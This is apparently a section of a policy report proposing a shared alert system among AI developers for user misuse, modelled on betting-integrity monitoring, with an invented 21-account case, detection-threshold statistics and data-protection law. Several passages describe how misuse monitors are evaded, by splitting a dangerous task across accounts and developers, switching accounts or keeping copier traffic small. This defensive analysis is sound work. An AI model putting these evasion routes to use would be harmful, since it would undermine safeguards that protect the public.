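- **The duty contacts** are four named people at each member, as at IBIA, with one reachable at any hour. They should come from the teams that investigate misuse, because they need access to the logs. Sales and model-training staff shouldn't be on the list.
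- **The coordinator** works for the shared body. This person circulates the alert, chases replies, tests the innocent explanations, decides whether the activity is suspicious and eventually closes the alert.

Each developer, not the coordinator, decides under its own terms what happens to an account, just as each betting operator decides whether to suspend a market.

An alert form for AI misuse is harder to design than one for betting. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Integrity monitoring* requires an operator to give its monitor the time, odds, location, stake, winnings, type of bet and chosen outcome for each unusual bet, and allows it to remove the customer's identity. Those seven fields cover almost everything that matters about a bet. An AI alert also needs a written description because a conversation with a model doesn't fit into fixed fields, and that description is where private or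 dangerous details are most likely to slip through.

| Field | What the reporter enters |
|---|---|
| Reference | Sender, time of filing, a contact to call |
| Type | Kind of misuse; whether it is commercial copying or a danger to the public |
| Urgency | Urgent or ordinary, with the reason |
| Activity | First and last dates, number of accounts, what links them |
| Description | The pattern in plain words, without customers' names or anything that would help a reader do the task |
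| Search terms | Addresses, payment details or other permitted indicators, each with an expiry date |
| Evidence | Whether it rests on an automatic filter, a staff review or an outside tip |
| Explanations checked | For example a university course, a business customer or a hired tester |
| Handling | What the sender has already done, and whether visible action could warn the users |

Recipients answer with one of four results: match, possible match, no match or could not search. They also state what they searched and the period the search covered.

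Removing private details will probably take more work than anything else on the form. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), which had a sample of only 18 security practitioners, 17 named it as a challenge in sharing threat reports, while seven named converting reports into different formats. Fourteen wanted AI to help find and remove private information, but the same number lacked confidence that AI would handle sharing tasks correctly. A reasonable compromise is to have software mark passages that may contain private details and a person approve the form before it goes out.

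A betting alert has a natural deadline, because the match will start whether or not anyone has replied. AI misuse usually has no such moment, so the urgency field has to set the pace:

| Step | Urgent | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter files after finding no innocent explanation | 4 hours | 5 days |
| Coordinator circulates the alert | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Members send a first reply | 12 hours | 5 days |
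| Coordinator decides whether it is suspicious | 12 hours after replies are due | 5 days after replies are due |
| Coordinator closes the alert or sets a new review date | 14 days | 30 days |

The 12-hour reply deadline comes from Mississippi and the five-day filing limit from Pennsylvania. The other figures are guesses that members would need to adjust with practice. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if meeting them requires a finished analysis. A first reply should therefore include only what a quick search found. AGCO's *Internet Gaming Notification Matrix* (2026) sets a good example for reports to the regulator by requiring operators to submit what they have without delay and send the missing details later.

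### Twenty-one accounts

This case is invented. Six developers, A to F, belong to the scheme.

At 9:00 on Tuesday, an automatic filter at A flags several conversations. A reviewer finds 14 accounts, all less than ten days old, that share three payment cards. Each account has asked about a different part of a task that could hurt a lot of people. Most of the questions would seem harmless coming from a student, and no single account has asked for enough to cause alarm.

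**12:00.** The reviewer has ruled out a university course, a business customer and the outside testers that A hires to probe its models. A saves the records and makes its models refuse more requests from these accounts, but doesn't close the accounts yet. The users see ordinary refusals, which they have seen before.

At 13:30, A files an urgent alert. The coordinator removes one sentence that describes the task too exactly and sends the alert to the other five at 14:00. First replies are due by 2:00 the next morning.

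**14:04.** F answers "no match" after four minutes. That is very fast, so the coordinator calls to ask what F searched. F's contact had checked only accounts that F had already banned. A colleague starts a proper search.

**18:30.** B reports a match. Five of its accounts used two of the three cards and asked about parts of the task that A's users hadn't mentioned.

**20:00.** C finds nothing in 30 days of payment and network records. D finds nothing among its ordinary customers but adds that it couldn't search one large business customer's traffic because it doesn't keep those conversations.

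**23:40.** E has two accounts that used a network address in the alert. The address belongs to a VPN, so this is weak evidence on its own. But E's reviewer reads the conversations and finds that they continue B's, so E reports a match. At 1:10, F's second search also returns no matches.

**Wednesday, 7:00.** The coordinator now has 21 accounts at three developers. Independent matches make the suspicion more likely to be right, but a company that tests AI models for safety might also produce them by putting the same dangerous-looking questions to several models. The coordinator asks all six developers whether they have hired such a company, and checks whether the questions come from a public test. Both answers are no. A specialist reads the three developers' written summaries and concludes that the parts fit together.

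**11:00.** The coordinator marks the activity as suspicious, 26 hours after the filter first flagged it, and tells all six members why. The coordinator also refers the case to the authority that members have chosen for this type of danger. This referral is separate from any legal duty a developer has to report the case. The authority asks the developers to take no visible action before 17:00. All three developers still have the stricter refusals on, so the users gain little from the delay. After 17:00, A, B and E each decide to close the users' accounts.

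**21:00.** C, which had found nothing, sees a new account paying with one of the three cards. It reviews the account and restricts it that evening.

**Two weeks later**, the authority hasn't said what it found. The coordinator closes the alert as "suspicious, referred, outcome unknown", deletes the expired search terms and sets a date in three months to ask again.

The group in this example was easy to match because it reused its cards. If it had used new ones, B would have had to recognise the questions themselves, and might well have answered "no match" in good faith.

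### How the procedure goes wrong

Late replies are the easiest failure to detect. The coordinator can record each member's typical reply time and share of late replies, and circulate both every quarter, as IBIA does with response rates. If a member is late only at weekends, it probably has too few people on duty then. If it doesn't reply at all, its named contacts may have left the company. Sending an occasional test message would let the coordinator discover this before a real alert.

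Publishing reply times can encourage a worse habit, which is replying "nothing seen" because it is the quickest answer. F's first reply is an example. A member that does this often will have very fast replies, vague descriptions of its searches and almost no matches over many alerts, while similar companies find some. None of these signs proves carelessness, since a developer with few users may have nothing to find. The better check is to review each case after it ends and see whether the member had accounts that a proper search would have caught. According to the code, IBIA monitors the quality of replies as well as their speed. AI developers should do the same from the start.

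Some alerts are never closed because the reporter thinks that the coordinator is dealing with the case while the coordinator is waiting for an authority. Meanwhile, a customer who may be innocent stays under restriction. A growing number of alerts past their review date with no result entered is a sign of this problem. The Frontier Model Forum makes a related point, that information can fail to reach the right people because nobody has the job of receiving it or acting on it. The Pennsylvania Code offers a simple remedy by requiring operators to give the regulator remote access to a system that shows each report, whether the activity turned out to be suspicious, and what the operator did. A blank entry for either of the last two items shows that someone has forgotten the case.

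An alert can also leak to the suspect. IBIA makes every employee with access to its platform sign a confidentiality declaration, and members can't publish details of a possible investigation without its secretary general's consent. Developers that publish threat reports would need a similar rule, because one company's blog post could expose a case that others are still working on. If accounts at several developers go quiet or delete their conversations shortly after an alert goes out, before anyone has acted, the alert may have leaked. If this happens repeatedly, the coordinator should check who opened those alerts.

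Developers can also tip people off by closing an account, even if they leak nothing. Betting operators have the same problem, since anyone can see that a market has disappeared. IBIA's code forbids tipping off, but it also allows sanctions against a member that keeps taking bets when it knows there is evidence of corruption. When avoiding a tip-off conflicts with stopping help on a dangerous task, an AI developer should stop the help first and accept that the user may notice.

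## Setting the thresholds for an alert

In the invented case of the 21 accounts, an automatic filter at developer A flagged the first conversations. A filter like this gives each conversation a score, and someone has to choose the score at which it raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more dangerous users, but reviewers also spend more time on innocent customers. Betting monitors face the same choice, but it is probably easier for them, because fixed matches are likely to be much more common among matches than dangerous users are among an AI developer's customers.

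### How monitors score a bet

Betting odds imply a probability. Odds of 4.0 pay back €4 on a winning €1 bet, so they imply a chance of about 25%, or slightly less after removing the bookmaker's margin. A monitor uses a model to make its own forecast from the strength of the two sides, the score and the time left, and compares it with the odds. The two should stay close because both rely on public information. If the model gives a team a 25% chance of losing and the odds move until they imply 45%, either the model leaves out a relevant factor or some bettors have information that isn't public.

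*Using statistics to detect match fixing in sport* (Forrest and McHale, 2019) describes monitors that make this comparison during matches, using odds from websites around the world. Sportradar's fraud detection system makes the same comparison. According to a case study for the REF, Britain's official assessment of university research, models of this kind are central to the monitoring that UEFA and FIFA rely on.

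Some gaps have a publicly known cause, such as a change in a team's line-up. According to the University of Liverpool's *Sport integrity*, McHale also developed ratings of individual players, which help a model estimate how far such a change should move the odds. Analysts then investigate any remaining gap and judge how likely a fix was. They have to be careful when only one bookmaker's odds differ from the rest. As FourFourTwo's *Inside the secret fight against match-fixing in football* explains, that bookmaker may just have heard about an injury early or may employ a very good analyst.

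Forrest and McHale work through examples from real football and tennis matches. They report that the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears appeals against sports bodies' decisions, has accepted betting monitoring as primary evidence. Their paper is therefore a good guide to the method, but worked examples can't show how many fixed matches a system misses or how many honest ones it flags. They had also evaluated Sportradar's system in 2015, in a report that *The Use of Forensic Statistics to Identify Corruption in Sport* lists as commissioned.

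Winkelmann, Vienken and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity at Stake*, give more detail on how a threshold behaves. They used one large European bookmaker's records of betting during 1,097 matches in Serie B, the second tier of Italian football, from 2018 to 2021. They modelled the money staked on each team in each minute, roughly as follows:

log(stake in minute *t*) = expected level + *s*ₜ + chance

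*s*ₜ = 0.985 × *s*ₜ₋₁ + effect of recent goals and half-time + chance

The expected level depends on how much people usually bet on the team, its chances before kick-off, the score, any red cards and the minute. The term *s*ₜ is how busy the market is, which nobody can observe directly. The 0.985 means that a busy minute is likely to be followed by another, so a long surge after a surprising goal doesn't count as a series of separate oddities. Extreme minutes are also more likely in this model than under a bell curve, which would make many ordinary surges look nearly impossible.

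The researchers flagged a minute if the stake was above the 99.8th percentile of what the model predicted for that minute. This gave 195 flags, or 0.09% of the observations in which betting was open, but they were spread over 174 matches, almost one in six. The rate per match was much higher because each match has two teams to bet on and lasts more than 90 minutes. Anyone setting a threshold needs to choose a unit to count, such as minutes or matches, before deciding what rate of flags is acceptable.

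The flags don't seem to have found any fixes. The average flagged stake was about 19 times the normal one, yet the backed team won in only 30 of 175 cases. Someone who had bet the same amount on the backed team in every flagged minute would have lost 40% of their money. In a match between Lecce and Brescia, bettors staked extraordinary amounts on Brescia in several separate minutes of the first half, but the match was drawn and all of those bets lost. Nobody knows of a fixed match in those three seasons, so the study can't measure how well the method catches fixes. But it does show that very unusual betting isn't always a sign of a successful fix.

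### What accounts show that odds don't

Operators change their odds only when enough money comes in. In a busy market, the odds can stay steady even when an event is fixed, as Winkelmann and colleagues note. IFHA, the international federation of horse-racing authorities, reports that cheats split their bets to avoid moving the market, as the Sargsyan ring did. It also reports that some recruit customers who have been losing heavily, because operators let those customers bet more and suspect them less. IFHA suggests basing alerts on outliers, such as a change in odds that happens only 1% of the time, but warns that automated alerts mostly catch extreme cases.

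An operator's account data show who placed each bet, how long they have been a customer and whether the bet fits their history. A chart of the odds would not have shown the overlap between the eight accounts that bet on the Qatar tennis match. Australasian Leisure Management reported that Sportradar used account-level data in detecting 85% of the suspicious volleyball matches it found in 2023, and all of those in tennis and table tennis. This suggests that its analysts now rely heavily on account data in some sports, though we can't tell from these figures how many of the matches they would have found from the odds alone.

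AI developers have to start with account data because they have no equivalent of betting odds. The closest thing is probably total traffic on a subject, which 14 accounts asking about a dangerous task would barely change.

### Why most flags are false

Recall is the share of truly bad cases that a monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad. A monitor can have excellent recall and terrible precision if its base rate, the share of all cases that are truly bad before any test, is low enough. Bayes' rule gives the relationship:

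P(fixed | flag) = P(flag | fixed) × P(fixed) ÷ [P(flag | fixed) × P(fixed) + P(flag | honest) × P(honest)]

The left-hand side is precision, the chance that a flagged match is fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator monitors 1,000,000 matches, of which 1,000 are fixed. Its monitor catches 90% of the fixed matches and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It therefore raises 900 true flags and 9,990 false ones, so precision is 900 ÷ 10,890, or about 8%. About eleven in twelve flags are false, even though the monitor correctly clears 99% of honest matches.

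The base rate of one in 1,000 is plausible. Front Office Sports reported that Sportradar suspected manipulation in 0.21% of events in 2023, or one in 467. At that rate, precision would be about 16%. The true rate could be higher because some fixes go unnoticed, or lower because some suspicions are wrong. The number of events is also realistic, since Sportradar says it covers more than a million matches in over 70 sports.

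Suppose a second operator takes bets on all the same events and has an equally good monitor. If its mistakes are independent of the first operator's, its monitor will also flag 810 of the 900 true cases but only about 100 of the 9,990 false ones. Counting only the cases that both monitors flag raises precision to 89%, while recall falls only from 90% to 81%.

The reason is easier to see in terms of odds. A flag is 90 times as likely for a fixed match as for an honest one, so it multiplies the odds that the match is fixed by 90. One flag raises those odds from 1:999 to about 1:11. A second independent flag multiplies them by 90 again, raising them to about 8:1.

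But operators often make the same mistakes, because they react to the same news. If a player has a bandaged knee, both operators may flag the match. Suppose that 30% of the first operator's false alarms have such a cause and that the second operator always shares them. There are then 2,997 shared false alarms plus about 70 coincidences, against 810 true cases, so precision is 21%. The second flag now multiplies the odds of a true case by about 3 instead of 90.

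Agreement between two members counts for more when they rely on different kinds of evidence. IFHA makes a similar point about racing, where betting data can support other intelligence and vice versa. For AI developers, a shared payment card found at one company and a continued line of questioning found at another are stronger evidence than two filters flagging the same phrase.

### The same calculation for AI

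Suppose that a developer has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious, and that its monitor has the same error rates as before. The monitor catches 900 malicious accounts and wrongly flags 999,990 ordinary ones. Precision is 0.09%, or about one true flag in 1,100. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take more than 40 people a year.

A second developer helps less than a second betting operator, because both operators can see the same match, while most users of one AI model may not use the other. Suppose 20% of the malicious users and 5% of the ordinary ones also have an account with the second developer. Then 200 malicious users are at both companies, and both monitors flag 162 of them. Both monitors also wrongly flag 500 of the roughly 5 million ordinary users at both companies. Requiring both flags raises precision from 0.09% to 24% but lowers recall to 16%.

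| Illustrative case | True flags | False flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, one operator | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 90% |
| Betting, two operators, independent mistakes | 810 | 100 | 89% | 81% |
| Betting, two operators, 30% of false alarms shared | 810 | 3,067 | 21% | 81% |
| AI, one developer | 900 | 999,990 | 0.09% | 90% |
| AI, two developers, independent mistakes | 162 | 500 | 24% | 16% |
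| AI, two developers, 30% of false alarms shared | 162 | 15,350 | 1% | 16% |

The last row is the most worrying, because popular posts and outside testers probably do give AI developers many false alarms in common.

Recall is only 16% because 800 of the 1,000 malicious users in this example use just one developer, so no other developer can corroborate those cases. The first developer's own monitor correctly flags 720 of the 800. If members agreed to act only on corroborated cases, they would ignore those 720, and anyone who learned of the rule could avoid it by staying with one company. Corroboration should therefore give a case higher priority, but a developer still has to be able to act alone.

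Nobody knows how many accounts are malicious or how many users developers share, and the results depend heavily on both. If half of the malicious users had accounts at both companies, instead of a fifth, corroboration would find 405 of them, and precision would be about 45%. Members could estimate the overlap among accounts they have already banned, which would be one of the more useful things to learn in the first year.

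### Error rates in recent research

The 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate used above are close to what researchers get. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tests a method that scores a whole conversation for signs that someone is trying to manipulate a model over several messages. The method caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). Of the conversations it flagged, 81.5% were attacks. *Peak + Accumulation* concludes that the method's patterns are specific enough for production use.

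That conclusion depends on how common attacks are. They made up about 5.5% of the test conversations. If one conversation in 100,000 were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 81.5% to less than 0.1%. Unless a paper's test set has a realistic base rate, designers should recalculate precision from the two error rates and a base rate that is realistic.

A low false-alarm rate per conversation can also become a high one per customer, just as a low rate per minute can become a high one per match in Serie B. If each harmless conversation had an independent 1.2% chance of a false flag, a customer with 100 conversations would have about a 70% chance of at least one. In practice, false flags would probably be concentrated among certain customers, such as novelists and security researchers, so their chance would be higher than this and most other customers' would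 be lower.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its threshold for whole sessions because one false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. It allows false alarms in 5% of sessions. That rate may be tolerable for a filter that triggers another automatic check, but it is far too high for alerts sent to competitors.

Other researchers have looked for misuse spread over many conversations. *Magnet* (2026) finds that checking one session at a time fails when each session contains only a harmless-looking part of the task, and recommends tracking what a user has obtained from the system over time. This requires knowing which sessions belong to the same user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) states that it assumes this, and says determined attackers could avoid having their sessions linked by changing accounts, so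 it suggests stronger identity or payment checks.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, test a monitor that doesn't need to know who owns which account. It groups similar requests from different accounts, adds up weak signs of hacking within each group, and asks a language model to read the most suspicious groups. They hid simulated attacks in ordinary traffic:

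| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pooled across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Pooled across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |

Pooling helps in both settings, but its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a real service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. To catch 85% of attacks in the larger setting, the pooled monitor had to refuse 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9% for the ordinary monitor.

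Distillation should be easier to detect because it involves many requests. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tests whether a developer who sees only accounts' questions can detect a group of accounts that are copying a model. Khilar developed the method on about a million real chat messages, then tested it on 17 later weeks not used to design it. It caught simple copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks. It also raised false alarms in 1.8% to 1.9% of weeks without a campaign, above the 1% rate Khilar had set.

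This rate is per week, so it amounts to only about one false alarm a year. However, copiers made up at least 14% of the accounts in those tests. Khilar found no detector that was both reliable and powerful enough to use when copiers made up 2.5% or less of the accounts. On a large commercial service, their share would normally be much smaller than that.

Khilar's explanation is that ordinary users also act together, such as when a whole class has the same homework, so a campaign stands out only if it looks more unusual than the most unusual innocent group that week. Small groups of accounts running a standard mathematics test set off one of the detectors about as often as distillation did. Khilar also proves that if an innocent group that behaves exactly like the copiers appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the monitor may raise false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks, it can catch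 the copiers at most α ÷ π of the time. With lookalikes in 10% of weeks and false alarms allowed in 1%, no method based on the questions alone can catch more than 10% of such campaigns. This is much the same problem as the shared false alarms at two betting operators, and a second monitor reading the same questions would not solve it.

Another of Khilar's results is more encouraging for sharing alerts. When the monitor started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the total. The conditions were generous, since Khilar set the thresholds using the test data and assumed that the campaign's size was known. Still, the result suggests that a developer that can't find a campaign by itself might find most of it after another member supplies a few matching payment details.

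Khilar recommends planning for about twice the false-alarm rate a monitor is set for. Developers should also measure the rate in live use by having staff read a random sample of flagged cases, because the mix of users changes and a threshold may be wrong a few months after it is chosen.

### Asking, restricting and referring

With numbers like these, a single threshold for everything would be a mistake. Asking other members about an account, restricting it and referring the case to an authority do very different amounts of harm when the user turns out to be innocent. A developer should take a step when

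chance that the case is bad > harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly holding back)

If wrongly holding back is 19 times as harmful as acting wrongly, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. The ratios in this table are illustrative, for a fairly serious case such as organised fraud:

| Step | What it costs an innocent user | Harm of acting wrongly, compared with wrongly holding back | Threshold |
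|---|---|---|---|
| Ask other members | Some privacy | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Restrict the account | A service they may need for work | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Refer the case to an authority | Possibly an investigation | 4 to 1 | 80% |

For a possible biological weapon, failing to act could be thousands of times worse than acting wrongly, so all three thresholds should be far lower. A legal duty to report may also override the last threshold. The evidence needed to restrict an account also depends on how severe the restriction is. Refusing further requests on one dangerous subject does most people very little harm and is easy to reverse, so a developer can do it at about the same point as it asks other members, but it needs much better evidence to close the account.

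Betting operators can end up in disputes with customers whose bets they put on hold. These disputes drew the most comments when the Malta Gaming Authority asked the industry in 2020 about new rules for reporting suspicious bets, and one respondent said that customers can become highly aggressive (*Consultation Feedback*, 2020). To avoid tipping off a suspect, several respondents follow a procedure recommended by IBIA. They tell the customer only that the bets are under review, and an outside dispute body takes over if the customer persists. AI developers could similarly offer restricted users an outside reviewer who sees the evidence and can overturn the decision without revealing the alert.

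Even the 5% threshold for asking is hard to meet. In the AI example, the developer would have to cut its false flags from 999,990 to about 17,100, or one in about 5,800 ordinary accounts, while still catching 900 malicious accounts. The false-alarm rates that *Peak + Accumulation*, Brown and colleagues and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* report are roughly 70 to 300 times higher, even before allowing for customers who have many conversations. An automatic filter can't meet the threshold alone. It would have to pass its flags to a slower, more careful automatic check, and then to staff, before anyone outside the company heard about the case. Those checks would wrongly clear some malicious users, so 900 is optimistic.

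The effort is worthwhile when the developer does ask. If it asks about 18,000 accounts, 900 of them malicious, and the second developer's mistakes are independent, both will flag 162 malicious accounts and about nine ordinary ones. Precision is then 95%, high enough to refer the case. If they share 30% of their false alarms, precision is only 38%, too low even to restrict the accounts. The coordinator therefore has to rule out shared causes of false alarms before anyone treats a match as proof.

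A reply of "no match" has a much smaller effect. It lowers the chance that an account is malicious from 5% to about 4%. A developer would be wrong to clear a user because a competitor found nothing, at least while most malicious users stay with one company. Staff have to decide these cases from the developer's own evidence.

Eighteen thousand questions would also overwhelm the other members. Members could reduce the number by sending one alert for each group of linked accounts, as A did with its 14 accounts. If that isn't enough, they should raise the threshold for ordinary fraud first and leave the threshold for dangers to life unchanged.

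### How much proof a tribunal wanted

Few parties have tested betting analysis in court as thoroughly as the Albanian football club Skënderbeu. UEFA banned the club from its competitions for ten years and fined it €1,000,000 for involvement in match-fixing. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) dismissed the club's appeal in July 2019, which UEFA welcomed as further confirmation that its betting fraud detection system was reliable. In match-fixing cases, CAS generally has to be "comfortably satisfied" of the charge, a standard higher than the balance of probabilities but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

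Skënderbeu then appealed to Switzerland's highest court, the Federal Tribunal, and lost again. UEFA reports that this court found the detection system credible and reliable. But UEFA was a party to the case, and Swiss law allows the court to review arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, so the ruling is probably weaker evidence about the statistics than UEFA's summary suggests. Both courts were deciding about one club, after analysts had already examined the betting, so neither needed to know how often the system flags honest matches.

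Even a very high score doesn't prove that someone fixed a match. Forrest and McHale describe analysts investigating a match before they reach a final view on whether it was fixed, and CAS has accepted the results of that whole process. Betting data can also leave it unclear who was involved, as with the two charges against Luncanu that Parker dismissed. Similarly, an AI developer that finds a suspicious account still has to establish who was using it, especially if someone may have stolen the account.

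The Federal Tribunal also approved UEFA's practice of first imposing an administrative measure on a club and later bringing disciplinary proceedings. This is a fairly good model for AI developers, which could restrict an account provisionally on moderate evidence and close it permanently only after a fuller review.

Skënderbeu won a separate case against the Albanian football association, which had also punished the club, when CAS set those sanctions aside. *Decision of the CAS in the case KF Skënderbeu v Albanian FA* explains that the association lacked a proper legal basis for imposing them, although the panel did not dispute the betting evidence and considered UEFA's reports valuable. A developer could lose a dispute in the same way if it restricted a customer because of another company's alert and its own terms of service did not allow that.

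## Writing the data-sharing agreement

A developer needs a legal basis both for sending an alert and for acting on one. Its customer terms provide part of this basis, and an agreement among the members provides the rest. IBIA's code of conduct contains such an agreement, which AI developers can use as a starting point.

### IBIA's data clauses

Under the code, IBIA's members are joint controllers. They decide together why and how to process personal data, and they share legal responsibility for it. They appoint IBIA as their processor, so it handles the data only on their documented instructions and must tell them if it thinks an instruction breaks privacy law.

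This may not fully describe what the association does, because the code defines a controller as whoever determines the purposes and means of processing, and IBIA's own officer decides whether an alert is suspicious. A privacy regulator might conclude that IBIA is a controller too. The coordinator in the AI procedure would have at least as much discretion, so naming the coordinator as a joint controller from the start is probably safer, even though it would then need insurance.

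The member that raises an alert is responsible for informing the people named in it and for respecting their rights, such as the right to see or correct their data. People don't have to work out who raised the alert before complaining, because a different member that receives the complaint must answer it and can ask IBIA for help.

Liability follows a similar principle. A member that proves it was in no way responsible owes nothing. If several members took part in the same processing, each is liable for the entire damage, and a member that pays can recover the others' shares from them. If a court awarded someone €30,000 over an alert that three members had handled, that person could collect all of it from one of them. AI developers' lawyers will probably resist this clause more than any other, but without it a wrongly accused customer might have to sue several companies.

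Members also authorise IBIA to sign memoranda of understanding on their behalf with sports bodies, regulators and police, and to share personal data under them. Without this authority, 90 operators dealing separately with 20 outside bodies would need 1,800 agreements instead of 20.

If one of these bodies is in a country outside the European Economic Area whose privacy protection the EU hasn't recognised as adequate, IBIA must first sign standard contractual clauses with it. The European Commission adopted these clauses, which bind the recipient to protect the data. IBIA has authority to sign them only with outside bodies. An AI exchange would also need clauses between its members, because several likely members are American companies with many customers in Europe.

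The security clause calls for encryption, regular testing and the ability to restore data after a failure, as appropriate to the risk. Everyone who handles the data must be under a duty of confidentiality. Members can inspect IBIA or send an auditor. They can also object to a new subcontractor, and IBIA remains fully liable to them if a subcontractor fails to protect the data.

The code is weaker on deletion. IBIA must delete personal data "after the end of the Processing", but the code sets no deadline for doing so. Operators may also have to keep their own records. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Integrity Monitoring/Suspicious Behavior*, in its late-2024 text, requires them to keep reports of abnormal betting for at least five years.

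Under the Massachusetts rule, operators and sports bodies must keep each other's information confidential, but a sports body may disclose that information whenever it reasonably judges disclosure necessary to maintain the "actual or perceived integrity" of its events. AI developers could use a similar exception for "perceived safety" to justify almost any disclosure, so they should leave it out of their agreement.

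### Why AI developers can't copy the main clause

IBIA's platform agreement covers sporting data and the names of sporting participants, but expressly excludes the personal data of members' customers. This works because an operator can name a match and a player, and every other operator can then search its own betting records.

Operators share customers' details with authorities investigating a case, not with their 90 competitors. After IBIA reports a case, a sports body or regulator may ask an operator about the suspicious customers. The operator answers directly or, if the law prevents that, gives the information to its own regulator.

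The suspect in an AI alert is a customer of the developer. A tennis player named in a betting alert is already listed on the public schedule, but few people know which chatbots someone uses, and the evidence in an AI alert is a private conversation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. That includes an e-mail address and usually a payment card, and it can include a network address.

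AI developers could most closely match IBIA's exclusion by sharing attack techniques and general patterns without any information that could identify a user. An agreement could cover these in one schedule with fairly light rules, and customer-level indicators in a second schedule with the safeguards described below. Members could then sign the first schedule and start sharing while their lawyers negotiate the second.

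### The AI version of betting on an alert

IBIA's ban on profiting from an alert extends to members' employees. Each member must have a policy that strictly prevents staff from exploiting inside information, and the code gives betting based on an alert as an example.

An AI alert has commercial value too. Distillation patterns reveal information about a competitor's model, and an alert might also show that a large company uses that model and has just lost access to it, which a sales team could exploit. The agreement should therefore ban members from using shared signals for sales, product planning or training their general models.

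The ban on training needs an exception. Members will want to train their misuse filters on shared attack techniques, and this is one of the best uses of those techniques. The clause can allow this for filters used only to detect or refuse misuse, provided the training examples contain no customer data. The Forum's agreement already limits members to a list of safety and security uses, and competition lawyers will want their own limits.

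A betting operator can check whether its employees have placed bets, but it is much harder to check whether a product manager changed a plan after reading an alert. The clause therefore depends mainly on controlling access. Members should log who opens each alert and let an outside auditor compare the log with the list of permitted staff. The coordinator could also occasionally include a fictitious business customer in an alert and see whether a salesperson tries to contact it.

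### What European law allows

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. Consent is rarely practical here, because a fraudster won't give it. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests". The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), a draft from the board of European privacy regulators, explain when a company can use it. All three of these conditions must hold:

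- The company or someone else has a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, precisely stated and present.
- The processing is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would reasonably work just as well.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest.

Digital Policy Alert records that the board adopted the final version on November 10, 2026, so lawyers should work from that text. The conditions come from judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, and guidelines can't remove them.

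Suppose developer A finds a group of accounts running a fraud and wants to send their payment details to developer B. Stopping this type of fraud would probably be a precise enough interest, whereas "AI safety" would be too vague. A then has to ask whether B could find the accounts from a description of the group's methods alone, in which case sending the payment details isn't necessary. Finally, A has to weigh what would happen to an innocent person whose card matched, and whether its customers could reasonably expect it to share such details. A plain sentence in A's terms of service helps to show that they could, but doesn't settle the question.

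A must do this before it shares anything, and must document it. Each purpose needs its own assessment, so a good reason for warning B doesn't automatically justify telling the police.

The balancing step is likely to be the hardest. According to PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest*, most companies in a collection of cases on legitimate interests had trouble with it. The National Law Review notes that the 2024 draft also warned about security measures that analyse communications extensively, because such analysis affects the balance. This is a reason to send a few indicators after a staff review rather than pool conversations and search them together.

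The European Commission has proposed a change that would do little for misuse alerts. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers, would no longer count as personal data for a company that couldn't work out who the person was. But the recipient of a misuse alert is supposed to recognise the customer, so the data would still be personal. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the latest compromise text before the EU's member governments had dropped the change.

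### What American law allows

The main American limit is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act distinguishes the contents of communications from other customer records, as the copy on FindLaw shows. PolicyRisk's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, updated in April 2026, summarises the same distinction. The table gives the main routes for disclosure by a provider that the Act covers:

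| | To another developer | To a government body |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a communication | With the user's consent, or where necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property | In certain emergencies, under legal process such as a warrant, or under either exception on the left |
| Other customer records, such as an e-mail address | Allowed | In certain emergencies, under legal process, with consent, or to protect the provider's own rights or property |

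The emergency exception requires a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the information can't wait. This Act doesn't stop a developer from sending ordinary records, such as a customer's e-mail address, to a competitor, but the developer needs an exception to send them to the police. An agreement shouldn't let developers avoid that rule by sending records through the coordinator. IBIA's general authority to share with police is therefore too broad for an American exchange, and a developer should approve every referral that identifies one of its customers.

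The Act probably covers chatbots, although Congress wrote it long before they existed. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that both prompts and answers are contents. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website's server as communications, even though no human is at the other end. Pfefferkorn also points to a federal warrant for ChatGPT data that cited the Act, but admits that the agent may have copied a template. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* likewise concludes that the Act probably prevents AI companies from handing over chats in response to civil subpoenas.

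Specialists on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* broadly agreed, but they accepted that the Act's outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise. An appeal court already ruled in 2024, in a murder case published by the California Courts, that Meta and Snap fell outside the Act because they could access and use customers' information for their own business. Many AI developers also use conversations to improve their products, so the same reasoning might apply to them. The digital rights group EFF asked California's Supreme Court to overrule the decision, so it would be unwise to build an exchange that relies on that ruling.

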